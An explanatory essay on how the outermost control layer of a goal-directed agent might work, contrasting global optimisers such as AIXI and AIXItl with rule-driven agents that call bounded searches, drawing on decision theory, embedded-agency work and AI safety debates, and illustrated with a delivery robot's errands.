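# Top-level control in goal-directed agents: global optimisation or bounded search

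## An agent's outer layer and two ways to build it

An agent is anything that acts in an environment, such as a person, a dog, a robot or a program that buys and sells. *Agents and Environments*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's (2023) textbook on artificial intelligence, also counts worms, lamps and corporations. Most agents that pursue goals have several working parts, which can conflict. One part of a robot keeps it upright, another steers round obstacles, and another works out where to go next. Top-level control concerns the agent's outer layer, the part that can start, stop, redirect or overrule every other part and that no other part can overrule.

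An agent's outer layer could work in two main ways. It could be an optimiser, which searches a model of the whole world for the best plan and carries it out. Or it could run on rules, habits, commitments or trained responses, and use search for limited problems when they come up. The choice matters a good deal in AI safety. Much of the classic work there concerns an AI with an optimiser at the top, and researchers disagree about whether capable systems will have one.

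### A robot with a day of errands

It is nine in the morning, and a delivery robot in an office building has to bring a parcel to the storage room, fetch Sam a coffee, collect the post and tidy the meeting room. It has a map of the corridors, and its battery will not last the day without a recharge.

People face the same sort of problem every week. In *Cognitive Processes in Planning*, Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth (1978) had five people think aloud while they planned imaginary days in town. In one version, the planner leaves a health club at 11:00, must collect the car by 5:30, would like to see a film, and has ten errands that range from the vet to the florist. There isn't time for everything, so the planner has to decide what to drop as well as where to go first.

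The robot always follows some policy, which is a mapping from what it has observed to what it does next. A policy can be simple and involve no looking ahead. Poole and Mackworth describe a household agent that orders 48 rolls of toilet paper when the price drops below 90% of its 20-day average and fewer than 60 rolls are left. Otherwise, it orders 12 rolls when fewer than 12 are left.

To look ahead, the robot needs a world model, an internal representation it uses to predict the results of its actions. The world model includes the corridor map and estimates of how fast the battery drains and how often the lift breaks down. The robot also needs a standard for comparing outcomes. One standard is a goal, such as "Sam has coffee", which is either met or not. Another is a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers, and so can handle trade-offs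 such as a late parcel against a cold coffee.

Predictions are uncertain, so the robot has to weigh each outcome by its probability. The expected utility of an action *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*. The standard theory of rational choice comes down to a slogan, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* words as "choose the act with the highest expected utility". The theory has no opinion on what the numbers should reward. As Thoma explains in a chapter on decision theory, it rules out certain combinations of preferences and leaves the content of an agent's ends alone.

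Suppose it is eleven, the parcel is due at noon, and the battery is low. A parcel on time is worth 10, a late parcel 4, and a robot stranded in a corridor 0. If the robot sets off at once, it has an 80% chance of arriving on time and a 20% chance of getting stranded, for an expected utility of 8. If it charges first, it is certain to arrive but has only a 50% chance of being on time, for an expected utility of 7, so it should set off at once. If getting stranded were worth −20 instead, the expected utility of setting off at once would drop to 4, and the robot should charge first.

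The right number for getting stranded depends partly on the horizon, which is how many steps ahead the plan or prediction reaches. If the battery goes flat, the robot misses one parcel in the next hour, but by evening it has also missed the coffee, the post and the meeting room. In *Agent Design Space*, another section of their textbook, Poole and Mackworth point out that the parts of a single robot can have different horizons. The part that keeps it stable has to work as if it will run forever, while the horizon of the part that delivers a coffee ends at the delivery, however many steps that takes.

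Finally, search means generating candidate actions or plans, scoring them, and returning one that scores well. The component that does the scoring is the evaluator. Four errands can be done in 24 orders, and the robot could score them all. Most searches are cleverer than that. A* (pronounced "A star"), a standard route-finding algorithm, builds partial routes and keeps extending whichever has the lowest total of distance covered so far plus estimated distance left. The estimate can be as crude as the straight-line distance, ignoring walls. The concept of search has blurry edges, and *Searching for Search* (2022) says that "we don't even know what 'search' is", since the possible algorithms go well beyond the familiar examples. But A* and similar algorithms clearly qualify, and they are enough to state the two designs.

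### The two designs in pseudocode

The global optimiser has an outer layer that picks the plan with the highest expected utility over its whole world model.

```
GLOBAL OPTIMISER
repeat:
    model = update(model, latest observation)
    best  = the plan, out of all plans, with the highest
            expected utility according to model
    do the first step of best
```

The program carries out only the first step because the next observation may change the model, and a different plan may then rank highest. "All plans" includes far more than the 24 orders. The agent could wait by the lift, skip the coffee, ask a passer-by to carry the parcel, or unplug the photocopier to get at the socket, provided the model can represent these options. The program need not examine plans one by one, as a good algorithm may rule out millions together. But no layer above the search can limit which plans it considers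 or reject the one it selects. The purest example is AIXI, a mathematical idealisation with unlimited computing power. An agent of this type whose goal never changes is also called a "wrapper-mind".

In the other design, the outer layer does not optimise. It acts by rules, habits, commitments or a learned policy, and may call bounded searches. A bounded search has a stated problem, a limited set of options, and a limit on time or computation.

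```
BOUNDED SEARCH UNDER A NON-OPTIMISING OUTER LAYER
repeat:
    look at the latest observation and at memory
    if a rule or habit covers the case:
        act on it
    else:
        pose a problem, a set of options and a budget
        answer = search(problem, options, budget)
        if answer passes the checks:
            act on it
        else:
            keep the old plan, ask for help, or pose a new problem
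```

The robot's outer layer might have one rule to go to the charger whenever the battery falls below a fifth and another to take urgent parcels first. For the remaining parcels, it calls a route-finder to look for the shortest route, limits the search to one second, and rejects any route that goes through the laboratory. This robot will not unplug the photocopier, because its outer layer never searches for things to unplug. It will also miss some good ideas because its search is limited in this way.

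Poole and Mackworth's *Hierarchical Control* includes a working program very close to this design. Its delivery robot has three layers. The bottom layer turns the wheels and reports the robot's position and whether its one whisker is touching something. The middle layer heads for a set of coordinates and turns left whenever the whisker touches an obstacle. The top layer, which is a few lines long, holds a list of rooms, looks up the coordinates of the first, and tells the middle layer to go there within 200 steps. When the middle layer reports back, the top layer crosses off the room and moves on to the next one, even if the robot ran out of steps and never arrived. The top layer does no planning itself, though a planner could have written its list.

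Poole and Mackworth say that the obvious alternative, in which one reasoning engine takes in a description of the world and sends commands straight to the motors, "turns out to be a bad architecture". It is too slow, because the agent will hit the wall in front of it while it is still planning later actions. This is a good argument for fast layers at the bottom, but it doesn't rule out a global optimiser at the top, which could sit above the same whisker and wheels and rewrite the list of rooms whenever its best plan changed.

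### An agent that is a search, and an agent that has one

In 2022 two AI safety researchers, John Wentworth and Rohin Shah, discovered during a conversation that they had different designs in mind. It began with Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, which proposed making a trained AI safe by looking inside the network, finding the general-purpose search process he expected to be there, and pointing it at a target the designers chose. In the comments, Shah doubted that such a process would be there to find, partly because of how much computation search takes. He reasoned that if a system has enough compute to compare ten plans, or even a million, its success depends mostly on whatever generated those plans.

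Shah distinguished two kinds of AI that can both be described as searching. The first is itself an A* search. It has a state space for the universe, a set of high-level actions, a way of predicting the next state, and a goal. It observes its situation, runs A*, and executes the first action of the resulting plan, much like the global optimiser above. The second uses A* as a subroutine. It comes up with useful subgoals, turns each into a problem that A* can handle, calls A*, and acts on the result.

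Shah had been discussing an AI that is itself a search, while Wentworth had been imagining something closer to an AI that uses search as a subroutine. This puzzled Shah, because some part of Wentworth's AI must decide what to search for, and decide again every few moments. Shah asked whether the proposal was to replace that part with a fixed goal and, if the AI would work just as well that way, why training hadn't already made the same change, with reward as the fixed goal.

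Wentworth replied that searches call other searches. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, a route-finder looks for routes from Los Angeles to San Francisco or Sacramento, and it can use the same procedure for each leg. The errand robot's search for a good day would likewise call a search for a good route to the storage room, which might call a search for a way round a trolley. This is why a search that accepts many different targets is useful. Only what Wentworth called the "outermost call" therefore needs to be redirected, and the inner calls can keep serving it. Shah agreed that a trained program could have this structure and saw no strong reason why the proposal would fail on it, but still expected real systems to be tuned much more closely to the domains they had trained on, with search in a minor role.

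I think the important thing here is that the outermost call may or may not be the outer layer.

The robot's searches can call other searches, but no other search calls the top one. If the top search is "find the best possible day", and it runs all the time with nothing to stop it, the robot is a global optimiser, and changing that search's target changes everything the robot does. But a rule might call the top search instead, such as "at nine o'clock, and after every errand, ask for the best order of what remains". The rule sits above the search and can make a different call tomorrow, or none. Wentworth's point about recursion explains where the inner calls come from, but not what makes the first one.

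Shah and Wentworth also disagreed about whether the search in an adult's head could be retargeted. Shah doubted it, even given full power to read and edit the brain. Wentworth thought it would work, since people already take on almost arbitrary tasks, and gave the example of someone whose job had recently included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice. But Wentworth also said that most people mostly "operate out of cache", and that a person with one hardwired target would be single-minded in a way that normal humans are not. This concession fits an agent that uses search as a tool under some other kind of control better than it fits one with search at the top.

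### Selection and control

The word "optimiser" also covers two activities, which Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) distinguishes. Selection means trying options and keeping the best. A selection process can produce any option in its space, gets a score for each one, and loses nothing by trying a bad one, because only the final choice counts. Control means steering along the one path taken. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which flies once. Every correction affects which corrections are possible later, and full feedback on the flight comes too late to use.

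The problem of a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown odds is a borderline case between selection and control. The odds stay the same, so any machine is as good later as it is now, which looks like selection. Demski still classifies it as control, because every pull wins or loses real money.

A chess program is both a controller and a selector. It is a controller because it plays one game, cannot take back a move, and wins or loses by the whole sequence. But it selects each move by examining many continuations that never happen on the board, scoring them, and keeping the best. Demski calls this use of selection inside a controller the best known way to build very powerful controllers. The program can be judged as a selector, by whether it finds moves that its own evaluator scores highly, or as a controller, by whether it wins. These judgments differ when the evaluator is wrong.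 The selection also involves some control, because the program cannot recover the time it spends on each position, so a good search depends on choosing carefully where to look next.

Any agent that acts in the real world, including the global optimiser, is a controller in this sense, because it can live through only one day at a time. The global optimiser differs in that its outermost control works by selection. Demski offers the distinction between selection and control as a rough clustering, without a formal definition, and suspects that it may describe two ways of analysing a system more than two kinds of system.

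Selection among plans also has to happen somewhere, and Wentworth's *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (2021) illustrates the options. Someone searches a pile of rocks for the heaviest one that does not outweigh a reference weight. They can compare the rocks directly on a balance scale, discarding those that are too heavy and keeping the best one so far. Or they can weigh all the rocks first, enter the masses in a spreadsheet, and run the same procedure on the numbers. The spreadsheet takes more work, and a weighing or typing error can spoil the answer. But they can use it later to answer other questions, including ones they did not have in mind when they weighed the rocks.

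Wentworth groups thermostats with the balance scale and route planners with the spreadsheet. A global optimiser belongs with the spreadsheet. It cannot carry out all 24 plans for Tuesday and keep the best, so it has to compare them in its world model, which must cover everything the plans might affect. The rule to charge when the battery is below a fifth needs only a battery gauge.

### Direct and amortised optimisation

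Another distinction concerns when the optimising gets done. Beren Millidge set it out in Conjecture's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022), written for an AI safety company. Direct optimisation works out an answer to the present situation on the spot. For a situation *s*, it computes

*a*\* = argmax over *a* of U(*s*, *a*),

and it starts again when the situation changes. Amortised optimisation learns from many solved cases to produce answers directly, without a new search each time. Given past situations *s*ᵢ with good answers *a*ᵢ, training looks for the parameters φ of a function *f* that make the total error as small as possible:

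φ\* = argmin over φ of Σ L(*f*φ(*s*ᵢ), *a*ᵢ),

where L measures how far the function's answer falls from the good one. After that, a new situation costs one pass through *f*. The training is expensive, but the expense spreads over every later use, which is where the name comes from.

A direct version of the errand robot would search through the possible schedules each morning. An amortised version would have trained on thousands of old errand lists paired with good schedules, and would produce a schedule for a new list without searching. The two would differ even with unlimited computing power. Direct optimisation would find the best answer, while amortised optimisation would converge on the best guess at what an answer looks like, given the training data. If none of the old schedules used the goods lift, the amortised robot's schedules probably won't either.

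Most successful planners combine the two. In AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, trained networks suggest promising moves and estimate who is winning, and a search builds on the suggestions. People also seem to combine them, acting automatically when a task is familiar or their minds are busy, and planning when something is new and important. Millidge expected advanced AI to be a mostly amortised hybrid, but he was very uncertain.

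But a hybrid agent can have either kind of outer layer. In a global optimiser, trained parts suggest plans for the search to score. Under a non-optimising outer layer, a trained policy determines when to search and what to search for. So we can't tell which kind of outer layer an agent has just from knowing that it combines search with trained parts.

### How to tell which layer is outermost

An agent's outer layer is the decision-making part that no other part of the agent can overrule. To find it, we compare two such parts and see which one can interrupt the other, give it a different problem, or discard its answer when they conflict. We then compare that part with the next, and continue until no other part can overrule the one we have. Finally, we examine how that part makes its choices.

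A thermostat's outer layer is easy to identify. Poole and Mackworth's version has two internal states, off and heating, and the room can be cold, comfortable or hot. The thermostat heats when the room is cold, switches off when the room is hot, and stays in its current state when the room is comfortable. This one rule determines everything the thermostat does, so it is the outer layer, and it involves no search. The person who turns the dial can overrule it, but that person is not part of the thermostat.

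A route planner on a phone is nearly all search, but it doesn't control the journey. The driver starts it, types the question, and can ignore the answer. Poole and Mackworth note that Google Maps assumed, when they were writing, that every user wants the shortest travel time. A driver who would rather see the coast or avoid a certain street can reject the route. If the driver and phone count as one agent, the phone performs a bounded search and the outer layer is in the driver.

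In a typical chess program, the outer layer is, strictly speaking, a simple loop around the search. The loop waits for the opponent, allots some time, starts the search, stops it, and plays the move it returns. The search picks the moves but cannot overrule the loop. The loop uses little of its authority, since it sets the same problem every time and never rejects an answer, so one can predict the program's moves by studying the search and ignoring the loop. How much an outer layer uses its authority therefore matters, as well as whether it has any.

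The manager who hands out an office worker's tasks is not the worker's outer layer, for the same reason that the person at the thermostat is not the thermostat's. Inside the worker there is a search for ways to get the task done and something else that can stop that search, since workers go to lunch, object to assignments and resign. This outer layer could be a larger search, over careers and whole lives, in which the present job is one step of the best plan. It could also be a collection of habits and commitments with no overall plan.

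Ngo's *On goal models* (2026) tentatively suggests that the outermost loop in this case is control. Ngo is tempted to put selection on the outside and control on the inside, because a school student who wants to run a big company has to choose among plans before steering day to day. But the student needs some standard for choosing, and Ngo suspects that it comes from another control process, in which people keep adjusting their lives to fit an idea of themselves, such as "I'm a good person" or "I'm successful". One reader asked where these identities come from, and why people prefer some to others. If people compared possible identities and kept the best one, selection would be outermost again, and the example does not settle whether they do.

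An agent can also have no outer layer under this test. Poole and Mackworth mention that some of a robot's actions can bypass its controller, as when someone presses a stop button, and that human reflexes do the same. If one part can always halt the wheels and another chooses every destination, neither has complete authority over the other.

### Optimisers by design, in behaviour and by origin

An agent can behave like an optimiser without containing one. Theorems in decision theory show that if an agent's preferences among actions are consistent in certain ways, there are probabilities and utilities for which it acts as if it maximised expected utility. The agent need not calculate anything. According to *Decision Theory*, an article on Encyclopedia.com, the theory uses expected utility to assess the results of decision procedures, not as a procedure itself.

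Suppose an engineer works out the best action for every combination of place, time, battery level and remaining errands, and stores the results in a table where the robot looks up each action. In that building the robot behaves exactly like a global optimiser, but its outer layer is a lookup, with no evaluator and no candidates. If builders wall up a door, a robot that searches can add the wall to its model and find another way round, while the robot with the table still drives up to the wall.

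Demski's essay was a reply to a 2019 paper on "mesa-optimisers", trained systems that are themselves optimisers, with objectives of their own. The paper defined an optimiser by its internal structure, as a system that searches through possibilities for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Its example of a non-optimiser was a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle because people optimised its shape, but does no optimising itself. Demski thought this definition left out too much, because a plant also runs no search but is far better than a bottle cap at getting what it needs from a changing environment.

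Training a neural network is a search over its parameters, so an optimiser produced every trained network, just as one produced the bottle cap. The trained network may or may not be an optimiser itself. An amortised policy repeats and generalises the behaviour that earned reward in the past, and it may have no representation of reward. But Millidge notes that for some problems the most accurate way to reproduce the solutions in the training data is to solve each problem afresh, so training could build a direct optimiser inside the network without anyone intending it. Millidge thought in 2022 that this would be difficult within a single pass through the networks of the time, which had a fixed number of steps and could not branch as a tree search does. It looked more feasible across many passes, where a model writes something down and then reads it back as input. A search that arose this way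 could control the whole agent, or it could be one of several tools that a trained policy uses at times.

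## Global optimisation over a full world model

*The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), by the statistician Leonard Savage, gave expected utility theory much of its modern form. His son recalls in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020) that Savage summed up his approach with the proverb "Look before you leap", and the opposing view with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". Taken literally, looking before you leap means settling every choice in advance. At nine o'clock the delivery robot would have to decide what to do if the lift breaks down at ten, if Sam has gone home by eleven, or if both happen and the storage room is locked.

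A pure global optimiser would need a world model that covers everything affecting its results, access to every possible plan, and one utility function that never changes. No rules outside the search could constrain its choices.

Savage didn't think anyone could optimise over a model of the whole world, which he called the grand world. He limited his theory to small worlds, simplified versions that leave out most of the detail. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, points out that later economists mostly dropped this limit, although Savage had called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to use the theory without it. In *Making decisions in large worlds*, Binmore uses two proverbs to define a small world as one where you can always look before you leap, and a large world as one where there are some bridges you can't cross until you come to them.

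The limit matters because nobody starts out with consistent opinions. On Binmore's reading, Savage expected a person to make snap judgments, work out what they would believe after each piece of news they might receive, look for inconsistencies, and revise until none remained. Savage himself changed his answers to a puzzle about gambles when he learned, in a meeting with the economist Maurice Allais in Paris, that they were inconsistent. But a person can finish this process only if they can list all the possible news beforehand. In a large world, something that was not on the list will eventually turn up. Isaac Newton, for example, can't be blamed for failing to consider that a photon might be in two places at once. Binmore thinks a sensible person who meets such a surprise may reconsider everything, including which of two events is more likely.

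Savage's objection is about the labour involved. If thinking were free, it would lose much of its force.

### AIXI

The best-known account of what an agent could do with free thinking comes from Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. His agent, AIXI, deals with its environment in steps. At each step it sends out an action *a* and receives an observation *o* and a reward *r*, which is a number. Suppose it has reached step *k* and its life ends at step *m*. In the notation of Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, AIXI chooses its next action like this:

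```
a_k = argmax    Σ     ...  max     Σ     [r_k + ... + r_m]   Σ  2^(−length of q)
        a_k  o_k,r_k       a_m  o_m,r_m                      q

where q runs over all programs with
        U(q, a_1 ... a_m) = o_1 r_1 ... o_m r_m
```

The expression is easiest to read from the right. Each *q* is a program that serves as a hypothesis about the world, taking the agent's actions as input and outputting observations and rewards. U is a universal computer, which can run any program, and does not stand for utility here. The last sum includes every program that reproduces everything AIXI has seen so far and then produces the particular continuation being considered.

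Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. Suppose only two programs fit what the robot has seen. One is 10 bits long and predicts that the lift will always work, while the other is 15 bits long and predicts that it will work until Tuesday and then fail. The first gets 2⁵ = 32 times the weight of the second, which gives it a probability of about 97%. Unlike in this example, AIXI always has infinitely many programs left. It needs no initial corridor map, because it starts with all programs and drops the ones that predict something it doesn't observe.

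The square bracket contains the sum of rewards from now until the end, which is the total AIXI maximises. Sums and maxima alternate in front of it. Each sum averages over what might happen next, and each max represents AIXI picking the best action when the time comes. AIXI therefore compares plans that include a response to every possible outcome, as in the first proverb. The argmax at the far left returns the first action of the best plan.

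So AIXI has all four features of the pure design. Its world model is a weighted collection of every computable world, its plans are all the ways it could respond to what it sees, its utility function is total reward, and its equation contains nothing except the search.

The horizon *m* still has to be chosen, and Hutter calls it the only significant arbitrary choice in the model. Making it infinite doesn't solve the problem. In one of his examples, an agent that works for √*l* consecutive days gets *l* days of holiday, and only the holidays bring any reward. Ten days of work earn 100 days off, and 100 days earn 10,000. An agent with a fixed lifetime works for a while and then takes the holiday. An agent that looks ahead without limit never stops working, because more work now always earns a longer holiday later, so it never receives any reward.

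Hutter argues that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, but this doesn't mean that it does well everywhere. He imagines two worlds in which the agent's first action sends it permanently to heaven, where every reward is 1, or to hell, where every reward is 0. The action that leads to heaven in one world leads to hell in the other, so an agent that doesn't know which world it is in can't choose an action that avoids hell in both. Hutter proves a weaker result, that no other policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one.

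### Computing AIXI, and AIXItl

No computer, however fast, can run AIXI exactly, because doing so would require determining which programs eventually produce a given string of observations. Some programs run for a very long time before producing anything and others run for ever, and there is no general method for distinguishing the two.

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that no "anytime" algorithm can approximate AIXI as usually defined. Such an algorithm can stop at any moment with a provisional answer and gets closer to the right one the longer it runs, which makes it possible to approximate many quantities that computers can't calculate exactly. It fails for AIXI for two reasons. First, two actions may have exactly the same value. AIXI can pick either, but finding out that they are tied may take for ever, since a longer calculation might always reveal a tiny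 difference. Second, with an infinite horizon, the usual formula for the value of a plan assumes that the agent survives for ever, and no finite calculation can check this.

Leike and Hutter avoid the first problem by accepting any action whose value is within a small margin of the best, and the second by defining value differently. With these changes an anytime algorithm exists, but nobody running it would know how long to wait for a good answer.

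Hutter's own remedy was AIXItl, which is limited to programs up to *l* bits long and gives each one *t* steps of computation per cycle. These programs are candidates for running the agent, whereas AIXI's programs are hypotheses about the world. Each one reads the history so far and outputs an action, along with an estimate of the reward to expect if that program keeps running the agent.

A program could win every time by outputting an enormous estimate, so Hutter admits only programs that come with a proof that they never overestimate. AIXItl works as follows:

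1. Before it starts, it generates every string up to a set length, checks which of them are valid proofs of this kind, and keeps the programs that the proofs cover, provided they are short enough.
2. In each cycle it runs all of these programs on the history so far, and counts the estimate as zero for any program that fails to answer within *t* steps.
3. It carries out the action that comes with the highest estimate, takes in the next observation and reward, and repeats step 2.

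There are 2^*l* strings of *l* bits, so running each one for *t* steps takes *t* × 2^*l* steps per cycle. Each extra bit therefore doubles the time. Even if *l* is 100, which is very short for a program (about a dozen characters of ordinary text), there are about 1.27 × 10³⁰ strings. At a billionth of a second per program, a single cycle would take about 40 trillion years.

Checking the proofs takes even longer, although AIXItl does it only once. The time grows exponentially with the length of the proofs, and a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program itself.

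AIXItl matches or beats every program within its limits on length and computation time, but only as measured by the estimates that the programs can support with proofs. It ignores a program that acts well without such a proof. Changing programs halfway through a task is also a problem, which Hutter compares to taking over another player's game of chess.

AIXItl's outer layer is a search, although it can look like an agent that runs on rules because the winning program may itself be a set of habits or a lookup table. That program controls a single action because it had the highest estimate, and it loses control as soon as another program has a higher one.

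### Two errands and one battery

A single search at the top is attractive because it can trade every aim against every other. Suppose the robot has 100 units of battery and two errands to do before it reaches a charger. Errand A takes 10 minutes if the robot uses 60 units on it, or 12 minutes if it uses 40. Errand B takes 10 minutes with 60 units, or 20 minutes with 40.

If the robot plans errand A first and picks the best option, it chooses 10 minutes for 60 units. This leaves 40 units for B, which then takes 20 minutes, and the total is 30. A joint search looks at all four combinations:

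| Errand A | Errand B | Battery used | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| fast | fast | 120 units | not possible |
| fast | slow | 100 units | 30 minutes |
| slow | fast | 100 units | 22 minutes |
| slow | slow | 80 units | 32 minutes |

The best plan takes 22 minutes. Doing errand A the slow way saves 20 units of battery and adds only two minutes, while the same saving on errand B adds ten. A planner that considers only errand A can't make this comparison, because nothing about errand A shows how much time the battery would save elsewhere. If the robot had planned B first, it would have reached 22 minutes by luck.

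This advantage is quite general, because the joint search considers every combination that a series of separate searches could arrive at. It is therefore guaranteed to do at least as well, but only if the model and the utility function are right and computation is unlimited. Ten errands with two options each have 1,024 combinations, and that total grows exponentially with the number of errands.

A fixed rule can also waste time. Suppose the robot must always keep a fifth of its battery in reserve. It then has 80 units to use, has to do both errands the slow way, and takes 32 minutes, ten more than necessary. The global optimiser weighs the chance of a flat battery against the minutes saved, and runs the battery down to zero if the time saved outweighs the risk. That is the better policy when its figures are accurate, but the robot may need the reserve to get home when they aren't.

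Separate planners can reach the joint answer if they use the right exchange rate between battery and time. Suppose each planner counts a unit of battery as 0.3 minutes. Errand A then comes to 28 minutes the fast way and 24 the slow way, while errand B comes to 28 the fast way and 32 the slow way, so the planners choose slow for A and fast for B. Any rate between 0.1 and 0.5 minutes per unit gives the same result. So one outermost search over every action isn't strictly necessary for good trade-offs. But the right rate depends on both errands, and an agent that relies on such rates has to find them, either by looking at all the errands together or by adjusting from experience.

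The case for joint trade-offs is strong wherever aims compete for the same battery, money or time, but it doesn't establish how far the search should extend. The example of the two errands and the battery is small, with only four combinations and every number known.

### An agent inside the world it models

Demski and Garrabrant compare two agents, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the screen, presses the buttons, and can hold the entire game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change, and her brain is made of the same stuff as everything else. AIXI is like Alexei, but any agent someone builds will be like Emmy.

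Demski and Garrabrant offer their survey as a list of open problems. It also contains the materials for an argument that a pure global optimiser can't exist:

1. The agent is part of the world that it acts on.
2. To rank all plans correctly, it needs an exact model of everything that affects the results, which includes the agent itself.
3. This model has to fit inside the agent.
4. The agent's own computing changes the results that it is trying to predict.

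If all of this is true, no real agent can have the full world model that the pure design calls for.

An agent is part of the world it acts in, and this matters even for simple machines. Hutter gives the example of a robot that learns everything from reward. Once its battery runs out, it never receives reward again, so it can't learn that flat batteries are bad. He concludes that such a robot needs some built-in abilities, just as animals have reflexes and a protected childhood. This problem doesn't arise for AIXI, because nothing that happens in its environment can switch it off.

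It is easier to question whether the agent needs an exact model that includes itself. A robot planning a route has to know how fast its wheels turn and how long its battery lasts, but it doesn't need a model of its memory chips. Exactness matters if the agent has to find the best plan and be sure it is the best, but an agent that only needs a good plan can leave out a great deal.

Whether a full world model can fit inside an agent depends on what counts as a model. A memory that has to hold a complete record of its own contents has no room for anything else. Bayesian learning of AIXI's kind needs a whole collection of candidate worlds, and Emmy can't store even one in full detail. But a description can be much shorter than the thing it describes. A program can contain its own source code, and Demski and Garrabrant allow that an agent might know the true laws of physics and the exact starting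 conditions of the universe. Such an agent would have the right model but couldn't work out most of its consequences, which an optimiser needs to know to compare plans.

An agent's own computation can change the world it is trying to model. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone drawing a map of a road still under construction, when the builders will see the map and make sure the road doesn't match it. No mapmaker, however clever, could draw an accurate map. A milder version happens in traffic. According to *Feedback is central to agency*, a self-driving car searches for a plan by simulating the next few seconds or minutes, but the result changes how the car moves, which changes what other drivers do.

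An agent can run into this problem even when it is alone. Suppose it can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about money. If it knows itself well enough to be certain that it will take the $10, it assigns probability zero to taking the $5. The usual formula for what would happen if it took the $5 divides by that probability, so the result is undefined.

Agents that reason by formal proof can do worse. Such an agent might look for proofs about what each choice would bring, take the $5 if it finds a proof that this pays more, and otherwise take the $10. If there were a proof of the sentence "If I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0," the agent would find it and take the $5. The first half of the sentence would then be true. The second half would also be true, because formal logic counts an "if" statement with a false condition as true, and the agent didn't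 take the $10. So a proof of the sentence would make the sentence true. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, any sentence for which this can be proved can itself be proved. The proof therefore exists, and given enough time the agent finds it and takes the $5.

A little uncertainty about its own actions doesn't reliably help an agent. In another of their examples, an agent almost always turns left and believes it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects turning right to go badly, because the damage would have made it insane, so it keeps turning left.

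### Putting the agent into the equation

Some theorists have tried to repair AIXI by including the agent in its own model. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies the most direct repair, in which AIXI predicts its own actions with the same kind of programs it uses to predict everything else. If an adversary chooses the actions, the agent's predictions can fail even in about the simplest possible environment, which just repeats each action back to the agent. Nobody knows whether the agent would ever choose such actions itself. With an adjustment to how the probabilities add up, the agent does learn any deterministic environment.

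Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of a version that uses a "reflective oracle", a hypothetical device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the device. Where a definite answer would lead to a contradiction, it answers at random. With such an oracle, agents can reason about themselves and each other without infinite regress. Unlike AIXI, the oracle has an anytime algorithm, but the agent still needs unlimited computing power.

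*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses a related construction for agents that predict their own actions and observations together, as parts of one universe. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence of what the copy will do, and cooperate, whereas an ordinary game-theoretic agent will defect. These agents are also incomputable, and their predictions are consistent only if they all consult the same oracle. Meulemans and colleagues expect that any practical approximation would lose the guarantee that the true universe is among the agent's hypotheses, and they leave open how badly its performance would suffer.

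This work weakens one part of the impossibility argument by showing that an optimiser can model a world that includes itself without contradiction, at least if it has unlimited computing power and may sometimes answer at random. Nobody has shown how to do this with a finite machine that is smaller than its world.

### Searching a coarse model

The natural reply is that approximating AIXI is enough. The robot still delivers its parcels even though its map leaves out almost everything about the building.

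Demski and Garrabrant anticipate this reply and agree with part of it. They don't mind that AIXI is too slow to run, since theorists often study things that nobody would run. But they argue that AIXI avoids some of the problems that a real agent faces, which they call "different in kind", so approximating AIXI wouldn't solve them.

Some of these problems go away when the model is coarse. A person offered $5 or $10 thinks about the money, not the workings of their own brain, and has no trouble taking the $10. Similarly, if the robot's model represents it as a dot on a map with a battery level, the model contains no source code from which to prove what the dot will do next, so the robot can't construct the proof that trapped the other agent. The model can also count each second of planning as a second of delay and a little battery use.

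Global optimisation over a full world model works less well when other people are predicting the agent. Demski and Garrabrant describe someone applying for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character. Stealing from the employer may look profitable if the applicant considers only what happens after the theft. But an applicant who would steal won't be hired, because the interviewer can tell. A model that treats the applicant's choice as independent of what the interviewer already knows leaves out this connection.

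An agent that uses a coarse model also needs a way to choose how coarse it should be. Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent with limited computing power has to use its less accurate models most of the time and decide when to switch to a better one. If a fixed rule determines when to switch, an important decision is made outside the search, and the agent's design is no longer pure global optimisation. If the search determines it, the search needs a model of the agent's models, and the agent then has to choose how coarse that model should be.

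The impossibility argument rules out an outer layer that searches an exact model of everything relevant, but not one that searches a coarse model of the agent's whole situation. An agent with a coarse model is still a global optimiser, because the definition doesn't require the world model to be complete. Similarly, someone visiting a new city can plan the route in advance and work out the individual steps along the way.

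This kind of outer search keeps the advantage of joint trade-offs for everything in the model, but offers no guarantee for anything the model leaves out. The robot can find the 22-minute plan as long as the model includes both errands and the battery. If the cleaners have just washed the corridor and the model has no entry for wet floors, the robot will rank its plans as if the floor were dry. Observation alone may not correct this, because a Bayesian learner can only shift its confidence among the hypotheses it already has, and if none of them is right, it may swing between them forever. The robot needs a new hypothesis, and Binmore thought no amount of looking ahead could replace that kind of rethinking.

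## Bounded search inside an outer layer that does not optimise

Agents with a non-optimising outer layer still search, but the outer layer sets the search problem and determines what happens to the answer. These agents depend on mechanisms like one that stops a robot's wheels when they slip. Such a mechanism can prevent a crash even if the robot's map has no entry for wet floors, and it needs neither a theory of wet floors nor a list of plans.

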